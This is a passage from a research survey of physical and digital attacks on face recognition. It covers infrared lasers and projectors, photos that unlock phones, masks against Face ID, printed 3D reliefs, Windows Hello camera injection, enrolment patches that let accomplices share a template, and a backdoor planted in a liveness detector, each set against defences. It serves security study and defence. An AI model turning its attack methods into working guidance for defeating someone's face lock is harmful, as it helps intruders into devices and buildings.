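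The simulation works best for an attacker who knows the enrolled faces, the recognition network and the camera. The team also reports success with less knowledge, including against commercial models. Agile is a greater threat to a door that opens for any of 1,000 employees than to a phone with one owner. It also relies on a system that keeps taking pictures until it recognises someone, so a limit on failed attempts would help defend against it.

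Wang and colleagues examined whether Agile could get past existing defences and concluded that new ones are needed. A filter that keeps infrared light from the sensor is an obvious candidate, but it would be less effective against a laser close to the visible range, and a camera that needs infrared light to recognise faces could not use it. Software may also be able to detect the interference. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for infrared patterns projected onto traffic signs. It reached an F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, of up to 99 percent. A laser shone into the lens produces rings that look quite different from those patterns, and nobody appears to have tried this detector on faces.

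### Distance, alignment and onlookers

All of these attacks work over short distances. Agile assumes the face is 20 to 60 centimetres from the camera, and in *Ghost Attack* the camera and the screen were within about 90 centimetres of each other. A projector reaches further, but its light spreads out, so doubling its distance from the face cuts the brightness to about a quarter.

The attacker also has to hold still or correct for every movement, because the projected image has to stay on the right features and in focus, and Agile's laser has to point directly at the lens. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Omni-Angle Assault*, tried to relax this requirement by placing ultraviolet sources on a hat. They report better results from several angles against networks whose internals they did not know.

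Researchers disagree about how noticeable projectors are. Liu and colleagues consider a portable projector practical for attacking door locks and phones. Wang and colleagues describe projection equipment as bulky and highly suspicious, though they were promoting a laser hidden in glasses as the alternative. In the user study for *ProjAttacker*, 30 people chose the least conspicuous of three attacks from pictures, which does not show whether a passer-by would notice someone with a projector shining in their face. *Face De-Identification* criticises the field for mostly arguing about noticeability instead of measuring it. At an unattended door, the projector's appearance matters less than the daylight coming through the entrance. The survey found no standard test of these attacks against liveness detection under changing light.

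## Phones and laptops with depth or infrared cameras

Most of the printed and projected patterns described so far targeted ordinary colour cameras. Many laptops and some phones now also light the face with infrared or measure its shape, which makes a flat picture much easier to detect. The first laptops with face login did neither, so a picture of the owner could unlock them.

### Pictures that opened laptops in 2009

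In December 2008, the Vietnamese security group Bkis reported that it had logged into Windows accounts on Lenovo, Asus and Toshiba laptops with photos or videos of their users, even with each maker's face software set to its highest security level. Duc Nguyen of Bkis then demonstrated the attack at the Black Hat conference. The slides of his talk, *Your face is NOT your password* (Nguyen, 2009), give only rough levels of success. Without repeated guessing, success was high on the Lenovo laptops, medium on the Asus and low on the Toshiba. When the attackers tried many pictures, it was high on all three.

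The laptops differed in how much an attacker had to prepare the picture. A "plain image" of the user unlocked the Lenovo system, according to MITRE's *CVE-2009-0655*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws. The Asus system needed an image with the viewpoint altered to match the pose in a stored picture, according to *CVE-2009-0656*.

Nguyen told the three makers that they could not fix the problem and should remove the feature. He was largely right about software that only compares ordinary pictures. In *Face Biometrics under Spoofing Attacks*, Hadid tested an older kind of face-matching program on videos of 50 people logging into a laptop. It separated the right users from strangers perfectly, with an equal error rate of zero. But with its threshold set to reject 0.1 percent of genuine attempts, it accepted more than 80 percent of attacks with printed photos, phones and tablets.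 The program was correctly recognising the person in the picture, so better matching would not have helped.

### What infrared light and depth add

A laptop with an infrared camera lights the face with its own lamp, at wavelengths just beyond visible red. A phone screen gives off very little infrared, so a face on the screen appears dark or doesn't appear at all. Many coloured inks absorb visible light but reflect infrared almost as well as the paper around them, so a colour print looks faded. But some inks and toners show up in infrared, so infrared imaging doesn't expose every print.

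Depth sensing looks for the relief that a flat picture lacks. Apple's Face ID uses structured light, which TechInsights' *Apple Vision Pro* describes as projecting a pattern of dots and measuring how the surface distorts it. The projector and the camera sit a short distance apart, so each dot appears shifted sideways in the camera's image by an amount that depends on how far away the surface is:

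$$d=\frac{f\,b}{z}$$

Here $d$ is the shift in pixels, $b$ the distance between projector and camera, $f$ the camera's focal length in pixels and $z$ the distance to the surface. Suppose $b$ is 25 millimetres and $f$ is 600 pixels. A dot on a cheek 300 millimetres away shifts by 50 pixels, and one on the tip of the nose, 20 millimetres closer, shifts by about 53.6. On a photograph held at 300 millimetres, every dot shifts by 50. Tilting the photograph makes the shift change evenly from one edge to the other, without the local increase that a real nose causes.

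Popular Science's *Apple’s new Face ID system uses a sensing strategy* says the phone projects more than 30,000 dots. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, the phone combines the resulting depth map with an infrared image, turns both into a mathematical representation and compares it with the enrolled one. Depth therefore helps the system match faces as well as detect fakes. The faces that Zhou and colleagues projected onto a plain silicone head would probably fail here, because the head is not shaped like the victim's and an ordinary projector adds the victim's features only in visible light.

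Face ID also makes recorded data harder to reuse. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the camera randomizes the order of its infrared images and depth maps and projects a pattern specific to the device. It then signs the data before sending them to a protected processor, which makes it difficult to insert false images in transit.

Apple states that a random person has less than a one in a million chance of unlocking someone else's phone if the owner has enrolled one appearance. That is a hundred times stricter than NIST's limit for logging in. The phone requires a passcode after five failures, so five random strangers trying once each would have less than a 1 in 200,000 chance of unlocking it. The risk is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. Like other false accept rates, the figure covers only people who show their own faces. Apple says it trained neural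 networks to detect masks and other fakes, but neither document states how often a fake gets through.

### Phones that still open to a photo

Most Android phones have no depth camera for the face, and the printed-photo attack of 2009 still works on most models in consumer tests. Speight reports in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* that the British consumer organisation Which? had fooled 133 (64 percent) of the 208 phones it had tested this way since October 2022. The share was 53 percent in 2023, 72 percent in 2024 and 63 percent in 2025.

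Its Dutch counterpart, the Consumentenbond, found much the same. The Star (2019) reported that in January 2019 a photo opened 42 of 110 phones, or 38 percent. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports that 92 of the 133 phones the organisation had tested since June 2023 and that were still on sale failed, or 69 percent, up from 43 percent three years earlier.

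These are shares of models, so they don't show how many attempts succeed on a given phone or how many people own a vulnerable one. The two organisations also tested some of the same models, and the mix of brands may have changed over the years. But there is no sign that the problem is disappearing. Price is a poor guide to whether a phone is vulnerable, since the Dutch testers fooled an Oppo phone that cost 1,300 euros.

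A phone can pass the Which? test without a depth camera. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 use ordinary flat images and software that meets the standard for Android's top biometric class. Samsung's Galaxy S26 series also passed, although the S25 series had failed. In the 2026 Dutch results, Apple and Google were the only brands whose phones all resisted a photo.

Android limits the damage by not letting weak face systems approve sensitive actions in apps. Speight notes that most British banking apps and Google Wallet ask for a fingerprint or PIN on such phones. A thief who gets past the lock screen could still read messages and send emails from the owner's account, which may be enough to reset passwords elsewhere. Fairphone, Honor and Motorola told Which? that they offer face unlocking mainly for convenience. OnePlus pointed to a notice users must read before turning the feature on. Which? judged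 the warnings on several of these brands' phones inadequate.

### The Bkav masks of 2017

A phone that measures depth should reject a photograph, but a mask also has depth. Bkav, formerly Bkis, tried a mask on the iPhone X as soon as the phone went on sale, and on 10 November 2017 it published a video of the mask unlocking the phone (Bkav, 2017). The mask combined 3D-printed and handmade parts with flat pictures of the eyes, and Bkav put its cost at about 150 dollars.

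Bkav repeated the demonstration several times for Reuters, and the mask appeared to work each time. Fortune published the Reuters story as *A Researcher Says He Fooled Face ID on Apple’s iPhone X* (2017). But Bkav declined to enrol the owner again from scratch in front of the reporter, explaining that the mask needed very specific angles and up to nine hours of refinement.

The refusal matters because Face ID updates its template. If a face nearly matches and someone then enters the passcode, the phone adds the new data to the template. An experimenter who enters the passcode after each near miss could gradually train the phone to accept the mask. Bkav said it never used the passcode while making the mask. It also argued that a phone trained on the mask would have accepted it from other angles, which this one did not.

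The first statement is hard to reconcile with hours of refinement, because the phone requires a passcode after five failed attempts. Bkav may have deleted and re-enrolled the owner's face between trials, but it didn't say so. When asked about the limit, Bkav replied that it would matter only in a real attack and that its work was a proof of concept.

A second mask, shown on 27 November, partly answers this objection. Bkav said it turned on the phone's highest security options, enrolled the owner, held up the mask immediately and saw the phone unlock at once. If so, the phone had no chance to learn the mask. But Bkav did not disclose how many masks and attempts had failed beforehand, so nobody can calculate a success rate. It also did not say whether the method worked for more than one person.

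The masks also required good data about the owner's face. International Business Times reported that the researchers spent about five minutes scanning their subject with a handheld device, which is easy with a willing colleague. Bkav later suggested that hidden cameras in a room could capture enough in seconds, but it did not report trying this. Bkav also made smartphones, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

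Schneier (2017), in *Apple FaceID Hacked*, noted that nobody had independently confirmed the first mask, but he had no doubt that it worked and saw no cause for alarm. That seems fair. The demonstrations make it likely that a mask could unlock an iPhone X in 2017 with the owner's help. They provide little evidence about whether a thief with a stolen phone, a few photographs and five attempts could do the same, and none about later versions of Face ID.

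### AT3D: a printed relief with a computed shape

In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) presented AT3D, a method that computes a coloured relief to cover part of the face, usually the eyes and nose. They 3D-printed the relief and stuck it to the attacker's face. Unlike a flat patch, it has depth, and in the paper's examples it also resembles a real face in infrared.

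A computer stores such a relief as a mesh, a net of points joined into small triangles. The mesh for the eyes and nose has 35,709 points, each with three coordinates and three colour values, or about 214,000 numbers in total. If a program can move and recolour each point separately to raise the similarity to the target, it has so much freedom that it finds shapes that exploit peculiarities of one network and fail on others. It also produces stray points and surfaces that pass through each other.

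Yang and colleagues instead used a morphable model, a statistical description of how faces vary:

$$S=\bar S+B_{\text{id}}\,\alpha+B_{\text{exp}}\,\beta,\qquad T=\bar T+B_{\text{tex}}\,\tau$$

$S$ is the shape of the face and $T$ its colouring, while $\bar S$ and $\bar T$ are the averages over many faces. Each column of the matrices $B$ describes one typical way faces differ from the average in identity, expression or colour. The coefficients $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\tau$ set how much of each difference to add. (This $\tau$ is not the similarity threshold.) The program searches over 224 coefficients (80 for identity, 64 for expression and 80 for colour) instead of 214,000 numbers. Small changes to the coefficients still produce something like a face. Xiao and colleagues had restricted flat patches to face-like patterns for the same reason.

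The table gives the share of 400 digital portrait pairs in which one commercial service accepted the attacker as the target. The team computed every attack using an ArcFace network.

| Area covered | Flat patch | Relief, moving individual points | Relief, changing coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 16% | 28% | 54% |
| Eyes and nose | 36% | 75% | 87% |
| Nose and mouth | 9% | 32% | 50% |

Changing the coefficients sometimes did slightly worse than moving individual points, as it did against the open network CosFace when the relief covered the eyes and nose. In a test on another set of photographs, the commercial service accepted 85 percent of pairs when the program started from the target's features, but only 42 percent when it started from the attacker's. Part of the success may therefore come from wearing the target's eyes and nose. The published tables do not include results for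 an unaltered copy of those features, which would show how much the computation adds.

For the physical trials, the team made reliefs for 50 pairs of attacker and target. On three commercial matching services, the relief raised average similarity from 22 to 82 percent, from 9 to 84 percent and from 24 to 75 percent. As in the EAP trials of flat patches, these are average scores, not shares of accepted attempts. Four commercial liveness detection services passed 46, 48, 41 and 48 of the 50 pairs. Those services analyzed submitted images, so they could not measure the relief's depth directly.

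The trials on complete devices are more informative. Yang and colleagues tested two phones with colour and depth cameras and two access-control systems that also had infrared cameras. One device accepted 23 of 50 pairs, and the other three accepted 6, 7 and 3 of 10. Yang and colleagues don't say which results belong to the phones, but both phones must have accepted at least 30 percent of their pairs, because every device did.

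On the device with 50 pairs, the face matched in 33 cases, and the check for fakes stopped only 10 of those. The samples for the other devices are too small to rank them. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The paper also doesn't state how many tries each pair had, which matters for a phone that locks after a few failures.

These results show that adding a depth camera does not by itself stop an attack that uses a computed relief, but they cannot be applied directly to Face ID. Yang and colleagues withheld the makers' names and did not describe how each device used its depth data. A device that only checks that a face isn't flat may accept any plausible nose shape. A device that compares depth with the enrolled face, as Apple's phones do, also requires the shape to roughly match that face. AT3D estimates the target's shape from a photograph,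 and the paper doesn't show whether the estimate would be accurate enough to pass such a comparison.

### Eyeglasses for infrared cameras

A recognition network also processes infrared images, and an attacker can compute patterns to fool it. Patterns designed for visible light transfer poorly to infrared cameras, so Cohen and Sharif computed new ones in shades of grey in *Accessorize in the Dark* (ESORICS 2023). They found that printed greys covered about 55 percent of the infrared camera's brightness range, which was enough for a pattern on a pair of glasses.

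The networks compared an infrared picture of the wearer with ordinary photographs of up to about 360 people and returned the closest match. To impersonate someone on such a list, the wearer has to outscore everyone else. The program therefore raised the target's similarity $s_t$, lowered the wearer's similarity to their own photograph, and added a penalty for anyone who came close to the target:

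$$L=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\max\big(0,\;s_c-s_t+m\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of people on the list, $s_c$ is the score for person $c$ and $m$ is the desired lead. With $m=0.2$ and a target score of 0.60, a person who scores 0.50 adds 0.10 to the sum before averaging, and a person who scores 0.35 adds nothing. In digital tests on one network, this approach succeeded in 91 percent of cases, compared with 84 percent when the program only raised the target's score. The lead makes no difference to a lock with a fixed threshold, because the lock checks only $s_t$.

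Three people wore the printed glasses in a dark room lit by infrared lamps, and the researchers took ten pictures for each attack. Across six networks, the wearers dodged recognition in 98 percent of pictures and passed as a randomly chosen target in 78 percent. In 16 of the 18 impersonations, at least one of the ten pictures succeeded.

One of the six networks used Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik's defence, which trains a network on partly covered faces. Earlier tests had measured only how well the defence stops dodging. In this test, it cut successful impersonation from 97 percent of pictures on the undefended version of the same network to 37 percent. Results with the defence varied widely among the three wearers, who succeeded in ten, one and none of their ten pictures.

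The attackers knew each network's internals. When Cohen and Sharif tried the printed glasses on networks other than the one they were computed for, impersonation succeeded in only about 12 percent of pictures on average, and never when one particular network was the source or target. They also didn't test any commercial device, similarity threshold or liveness check. The experiment therefore shows that using infrared images doesn't by itself make a recognition network robust, but it doesn't show that printed glasses can unlock a laptop.

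### False cameras and Windows Hello

Infrared and depth sensing are useful only if the images come from a genuine sensor. Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system, can recognise a face with an infrared camera, and in 2021 it also accepted cameras that users plugged in. In *Bypassing Windows Hello for Business and Pleasure* (Tsarfati, 2021), Omer Tsarfati of the security company CyberArk described an injection attack in which a device that imitated a camera could send the computer an infrared picture of the computer's owner, and Windows would log the attacker in.

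The Record (2021) explained that Windows checked infrared input less strictly than input from an ordinary camera. An attacker still needed the victim's computer, specially made hardware and an infrared image of an enrolled user, according to Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021). Windows Central's *Researchers bypassed Windows Hello, but you probably don't have to worry* reported that CyberArk had no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack. CyberArk warned that other systems with plug-in cameras might have the same weakness, but had not tested any.

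Microsoft released a security update on 13 July 2021 and also recommended Enhanced Sign-in Security. According to MSPoweruser, this stricter mode accepts only trusted cameras. Apple signs its sensor data for the same purpose.

Until then, the difficulty of the attack depended on how hard it was to get an infrared picture of the target. They are much rarer than ordinary portraits, but a hidden infrared camera could take one. Tsarfati also listed converting colour photographs to infrared as a possible next step. If that worked well, an attacker could use any portrait on social media, and the check on the camera would be the only remaining defence.

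In April 2025, Microsoft disclosed another flaw in Windows Hello. MITRE's *CVE-2025-26644* describes it as inadequate handling of "adversarial input perturbations", which allowed an attacker to impersonate a user locally. This wording repeats the name of a standard category of flaws, so it doesn't confirm that a computed pattern fooled Windows Hello. The record doesn't specify whether the attacker used a printed object, a false camera or something else. STAR Labs' *Windows Hello* (2025) rates the flaw as medium in severity and difficult to exploit, and lists an official fix and no known attacks.

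Tsarfati's list of next steps also included manipulating the database where Windows keeps its biometric data. An attacker who replaced the owner's template with their own could log in at the genuine sensor with their own face, which has real depth and looks normal in infrared. They would not need a mask, a pattern or a false camera.

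## Attacks at enrolment: one stored face that several people match

Replacing a template, as Tsarfati suggested, requires access to the database that holds it. An employee who registers at an office door doesn't need that access, because the system stores the template for them. In *UniID* (2024), Wu, Cheng and colleagues described how such an insider could wear a small printed patch while registering, so that the stored template also matches a few accomplices. Afterwards, the system admits both the insider and the accomplices under the insider's name, and none of them needs to wear a patch.

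A liveness check at the door doesn't stop this attack, because the accomplice is a living person who wears nothing unusual. The fault lies in the stored template, which the check doesn't examine. A device that also compares the face's shape with the enrolled one, as Apple's phones do, might be harder to fool, since a flat patch barely changes the shape of the insider's face. Wu and colleagues tested only systems with ordinary colour cameras.

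### How close one template can be to several people

The embeddings of unrelated people are nearly perpendicular. Suppose three people have the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their sum is (1, 1, 1), which has length √3, or about 1.73. Scaled to length 1, it becomes (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), so its cosine similarity to each person is 0.58. No other direction is closer to all three, because the squares of the three similarities cannot add up to more than 1. For $n$ people at right angles to one another, the best shared similarity is

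$$s_n=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

| People sharing the template | Best similarity to each | Passes at 0.4 | Passes at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.58 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.50 | yes | no |
| 6 | 0.41 | yes | no |
| 7 | 0.38 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.32 | no | no |

At a threshold of 0.6, one template can therefore match at most two unrelated people, and at 0.4 it can match at most six. People who resemble each other can share a template more easily. If every pair among $n$ people has similarity $c$, the highest similarity that one template can have to all of them rises to $\sqrt{(1+(n-1)c)/n}$. For three people with $c=0.2$, this is 0.68, so all three would pass at a threshold of 0.6. For two people separated by an angle $\theta$, the formula reduces to $\cos(\theta/2)$, the value given in *Worst-Case Morphs* (2021).

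These values are upper limits because the camera at the door takes a new picture. If that picture has a similarity of 0.7 to the one used in the computation, and otherwise differs from it in an unrelated direction, the score against a template shared by three people falls from 0.58 to 0.40. Andrews, Tanay and Griffin (2019), in *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification*, measured this loss for ideal templates shared by two people. At a threshold that lets in one stranger in 1,000, both people passed in about 95 percent of cases with uniform frontal photographs, but in only about 40 percent with varied pictures from the web.

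### Choosing the people and computing the patch

*Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition* (2021) describes an earlier attack that adds faint noise to a digital picture so that, once registered, it matches many people. UniID uses a patch so that the insider can also register in front of a camera.

The attackers begin by choosing who will share the template. In a preliminary trial with one insider and ten randomly chosen accomplices, the patch worked for 9 of 10 single accomplices, 10 of 45 pairs and 4 of 120 trios. It worked for none of the 848 larger groups. Some accomplices were too far from the insider in the embedding space. Others lay on opposite sides, so that moving the template towards one moved it away from another. Wu and colleagues therefore search a pool of candidates for the best group:

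$$A^{*}=\arg\max_A\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mathrm{Sim}_m(V,A)+\mathrm{Agg}_m(A)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Sim}_m$ is the average similarity between the insider $V$ and the members of group $A$ on network $m$, and $\mathrm{Agg}_m$ is the average similarity among the members. Averaging over $M$ networks favours groups that also lie close together on a network the attackers cannot inspect.

The program then computes one patch $\delta$ for the whole group by minimising

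$$L=1-\cos\Big(f(V+\delta),\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(A_i)\Big)$$

where $f(V+\delta)$ is the embedding of the insider wearing the patch and $f(A_i)$ is that of accomplice $i$. This pulls the template towards the average of the $N$ accomplices. In one example, two accomplices' similarity to the template rose from 0.20 and 0.18 to 0.43 and 0.31, while that of another photograph of the insider fell from 0.66 to 0.57. All three passed the network's threshold of 0.24. A threshold of 0.4 would have stopped one accomplice. A threshold of 0.6 would have stopped both, but also the insider.

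Finally, the patch has to work after printing and on unknown networks. Like the methods used to design other printed patches, the program corrects for colour errors, averages over simulated positions and lighting, and uses several networks at once. It also limits the influence of any single network and randomly switches off parts of each one.

### Success by group size

Wu and colleagues tested six open networks with digital images of 100 insiders from each of two photo collections. An attack succeeded only if every accomplice passed. The table gives the success rates on Labeled Faces in the Wild when the attackers knew the network. The number of users includes the insider, so three users means the insider and two accomplices.

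| Network | Threshold | Two accomplices | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.41 | 97% | 61% | 11% |
| Mobile-FaceNet | 0.31 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| ArcFace-18 | 0.24 | 100% | 66% | 11% |
| ArcFace-50 | 0.24 | 85% | 5% | 0% |
| MagFace-18 | 0.24 | 100% | 69% | 12% |
| MagFace-50 | 0.24 | 85% | 6% | 0% |

Averaged over both collections, the attack's success rate falls from 99 percent with one accomplice to 89 percent with two, 69 percent with three and 11 percent with ten. The networks whose names end in 50 are deeper than those ending in 18 and were trained on a larger collection. At the same threshold, they resist attacks with many accomplices much better, presumably because they distinguish people more clearly.

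The thresholds are low compared with the 0.52 to 0.55 that Kim and colleagues estimated for strict systems. When Wu and colleagues raised the threshold on MagFace-18, the attack could still succeed at 0.6, though with fewer accomplices. At the strict end of that range, the network would have rejected nearly 40 percent of its rightful users. A high threshold is therefore impractical for this network, but MagFace-18 is one of the weaker of the six, and a better network might work with a stricter threshold.

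The next table covers systems whose internals the attackers did not use. Face++ and ArcSoft are commercial systems. The last two rows come from a trial in which insiders wore printed patches.

| System | One accomplice | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace-18, digital | 95% | 79% | 45% |
| MagFace-18, digital | 98% | 71% | 36% |
| MagFace-50, digital | 95% | 62% | 20% |
| Face++, digital | 81% | 45% | 20% |
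| ArcSoft, digital | 86% | 27% | 12% |
| Face++, printed | 87% | 41% | at most 2% |
| ArcSoft, printed | 86% | 47% | at most 2% |

The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 79 percent for three users in the black-box setting. That figure comes from an open network, and the best commercial result for three users is 47 percent. The trial with printed patches involved only 20 volunteers, aged 20 to 30. ArcSoft's higher rate in that trial may reflect the different people or the larger patch. The method selects compatible groups, so the rates don't apply to an insider who wants to admit two particular friends.

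A success rate of 86 or 87 percent with one accomplice is high for a printed attack on unknown commercial software. The attackers have an advantage over an ordinary impostor because they can move the template towards the accomplice instead of making the accomplice look like a fixed target. The accomplice can also return many times once the template is in place. With two accomplices, the systems accepted 62 to 71 percent of consecutive video frames.

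Bright light weakened the attack. The success rate stayed above 80 percent between 200 and 400 lux, which is typical of indoor rooms, but fell to about 10 percent at 600 lux. Ordinary daylight reaches thousands of lux, so an outdoor gate may be much harder to attack, although Wu and colleagues consider most outdoor light dimmer than 600 lux.

### A patch for everyone, or a template that drifts

UniID needs photographs of the accomplices in advance. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that doesn't need them because the accomplices wear the patch too. The patch covers the features that best distinguish people, so everyone who wears it looks similar to the network. An insider registers while wearing the patch, and anyone with a copy can then try to pass. The team tested 25 pairings of insider and attacker on three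 access devices with liveness checks, allowing each attacker to adjust the patch up to three times. One device accepted all 25 and another accepted 5. When the attackers added a medical mask, which hid more of their own features, all three devices accepted every pairing. Unlike with UniID, the attacker wears a visible patch at the door, which a guard or a patch detector could detect.

An outsider may be able to alter a template without attending enrolment. Some systems, like Face ID, keep updating the template with newly accepted pictures. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) simulated an attacker who wears a series of computed glasses, each moving the template a little closer to the attacker's own face. Eventually the attacker passes without glasses, while the owner notices little change. The attack succeeded for over 70 percent of attacker-victim pairs within ten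 added pictures when the attacker had full knowledge of the network, and for about 15 percent on unknown networks. The simulation added the glasses digitally, so these rates don't reflect any drop in success caused by printing them.

The reverse approach leaves the templates alone and searches for faces that match many of them. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, raised an impostor's chance of success within 30 attempts by a factor of up to 9.5. At a false accept rate of one in 100,000, that chance is below 0.3 percent, far lower than a chosen accomplice's chance of matching a poisoned template.

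### A backdoor in the liveness detector

*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, 2025) describes an attack that poisons the training data of the liveness detector instead of a template. The attacker picks one fake, such as a face shown on a particular screen, and embeds its features almost invisibly in pictures of live people. A detector trained on these pictures, all labelled "live", learns to accept the chosen fake while still rejecting most others.

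The attack assumes that someone can replace a large part of the training set. In the main results, the team replaced 50 to 80 percent of the live images. With 60 percent replaced, one detector accepted the chosen fake every time, and its average error on ordinary tests fell slightly, from 2.6 to 2.0 percent. A developer checking only that error would see nothing wrong. Another detector also accepted the fake every time with 50 percent replaced, but its error rose from 12.7 to 19.1 percent, which a developer might notice. On a different photo collection, the attack succeeded only 43 percent of the time with 80 percent replaced.

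An attacker who controls half the training images already has extensive access to the manufacturer's operation. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) assumed less access, with an insider adding between a few and a few tens of samples to the training set of a face-badge system, but the target was the recognition model, not a liveness detector.

A poisoned template requires only permission to enrol, affects one record, and disappears when an administrator deletes it. A poisoned detector affects every device that uses it, and the manufacturer has to retrain it to remove the backdoor. But the detector helps the attacker less at each lock, because the fake still has to match an enrolled face. The experiment tested one chosen fake for each photo collection and did not include face matching, so it doesn't show that a backdoor would open a particular person's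 lock.

### Defences at enrolment

The simplest defence against a patch is to have someone watch the registration. Wu and colleagues surveyed 52 people, of whom about 85 percent said nobody had supervised their registration and roughly half said they had at some point enrolled by uploading a photograph. The team did not test supervision, and they suggest that an untrained guard might not recognise a patch as an attack. The guard would not need to recognise the attack if the rule were that nothing may cover the face.

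Passport offices face a similar problem with morphs, photographs that blend two people's faces so that both can use one passport. NIST advises in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) that trusted photo capture can significantly reduce this threat. For a door system, that would mean taking the picture on site instead of accepting an upload.

Chen and colleagues recommend liveness detection at registration. This should help against uploaded or synthetic pictures, but an insider wearing a patch would pass as a live person, so the system also needs to detect the patch. Wu and colleagues tested patch detectors designed for general image classification, and UniID still succeeded in 79 percent of cases with one accomplice. Detectors trained on faces might do better, but Wu and colleagues didn't test any.

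A system can also compare each new template with those of existing users. NIST lists this duplicate search among the improvements in its identity guidelines, and Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports early signs that high match scores for several people can reveal morphs at passport renewal. Nobody appears to have tried this against UniID. The search could expose accomplices who are already enrolled, such as staff without access to a particular room, but it would miss outsiders, who have no template to match.

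Comparing the new template with a trusted picture of the insider avoids that gap. *Face Re-morphing* (2026) explains that a blended face scores lower against a contributor's live picture than two ordinary pictures of that person score against each other. Ngan and Grother report that morph detectors using a trusted second picture perform more consistently on unfamiliar morphs than those that examine only one picture. However, UniID may leave a weaker signal. In the example above, the insider's score fell only from 0.66 to 0.57, and a new hairstyle or poor lighting might cause a similar drop.

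Researchers have tested two further defences against the related attacks. Chen and colleagues retrained a network to distinguish people even when they share a pattern. This reduced the similarity between patch wearers at first, but further training damaged ordinary recognition and the protection faded. Lovisotto and colleagues had more success with a check for template updates that keep moving in the same direction. It caught over 99 percent of attacks no later than the second added picture, with equal error rates of about 7 to 14 percent. False alarms do little harm, because the system can discard an update without locking out the user. The check doesn't help against UniID, which poisons the template at the start.

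Re-enrolment would remove a poisoned template if the system deleted the old one and someone checked that the insider's face was uncovered. Without that check, the insider could register the patch again. None of these studies measured how well periodic re-enrolment works.

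## Computed face images and synthetic video in remote identity checks

Many banks, shops and employers let people register or log in from home. An attacker can then send a file containing a computed photograph or generated video, whereas an insider who registers with a patch has to wear it in front of a camera. The remote attacker controls the phone that should take the picture and doesn't need accurate printing or a bright projector.

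An attacker who has a photograph of the victim already has an image that the machine can match to the victim. A computed image is useful mainly when a person will also look at it, because it can match the victim while looking like somebody else to a human observer.

### A stranger's portrait that matches the target

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, describes a way to make such portraits. The researchers could also choose some of the stranger's features, so that a portrait of a man matched a photograph of a woman.

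The method relies on a network placing faces that share an attribute, such as gender or skin colour, relatively close together on the sphere of embeddings. Kim and colleagues conjectured that each group of such faces contains a smaller sphere with fewer dimensions, on which nearly every point corresponds to a face with that attribute. To check this, they collected the embeddings of thousands of faces with one attribute and found the directions in which the embeddings varied most. A generator then turned mixtures of those directions into pictures. The pictures kept the attribute well for gender and skin colour but less well for age, since some based on children under ten looked older.

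To disguise a target, the attacker moves the target's embedding to the nearest point on the smaller sphere. Suppose embeddings had only three coordinates, the target's embedding was (0.60, 0.48, 0.64), and male faces had a third coordinate of zero. Setting that coordinate to zero and rescaling gives (0.78, 0.62, 0), which has a similarity of 0.77 to the target's embedding. The generator turns this point into a man's face, which the network still places close to the target.

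If embeddings have $d$ dimensions and the smaller sphere lies in $k$ of them, the average result for a random target is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos^2\theta\big]=\frac{k}{d}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the target and the nearest point. Kim and colleagues used $k=100$. With 512 dimensions, this gives a typical similarity of 0.44. To reach a threshold $\tau$, an attacker therefore needs roughly $k=d\tau^2$ directions.

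| Similarity threshold | Directions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.24, about the level Kim and colleagues used for one open network | 30 |
| 0.34, which they describe as the upper end for many systems | 60 |
| 0.55, as on the gesture-controlled drone | 155 |

Real faces turned out to lie somewhat closer to the smaller sphere than random directions do, so an attacker may need fewer.

### One hundred comparisons chosen in advance

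A commercial service returns only a confidence score for each pair of pictures, not its embeddings. Kim and colleagues therefore used the service's scores for the target against 100 reference faces to estimate the target's position in their own network, as they did in their later attack in *Breaking High Confidence*. The attack is "non-adaptive" because the attackers choose all 100 comparisons before seeing any result. Most black-box attacks instead keep adjusting one image according to the latest score, and a service can look for that pattern of queries.

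The figure of 100 excludes the scores needed to correct for the fact that the reference faces partly resemble one another. For this correction, the attackers need the service's scores comparing the reference faces with each other, which means up to 10,000 scores, or 4,950 if each pair counts once. They can collect these in advance and reuse them for every target. In the best case on Amazon's service, omitting the correction lowered the success rate from 94 to 69 percent.

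The table gives the share of computed faces that Amazon's service matched to the target and that also showed the intended gender. The service's default confidence threshold is 0.8, and Amazon recommends 0.99 for law enforcement.

| Photo collection | Gender shown | No queries, 0.8 | 100 queries, 0.8 | 100 queries, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | male | 48% | 91% | 6% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | female | 24% | 86% | 5% |
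| FairFace | male | 0.01% | 94% | 14% |
| FairFace | female | 0% | 91% | 12% |

These results are for the better of two generators. The other generator's success rate at the default threshold was 67 to 84 percent.

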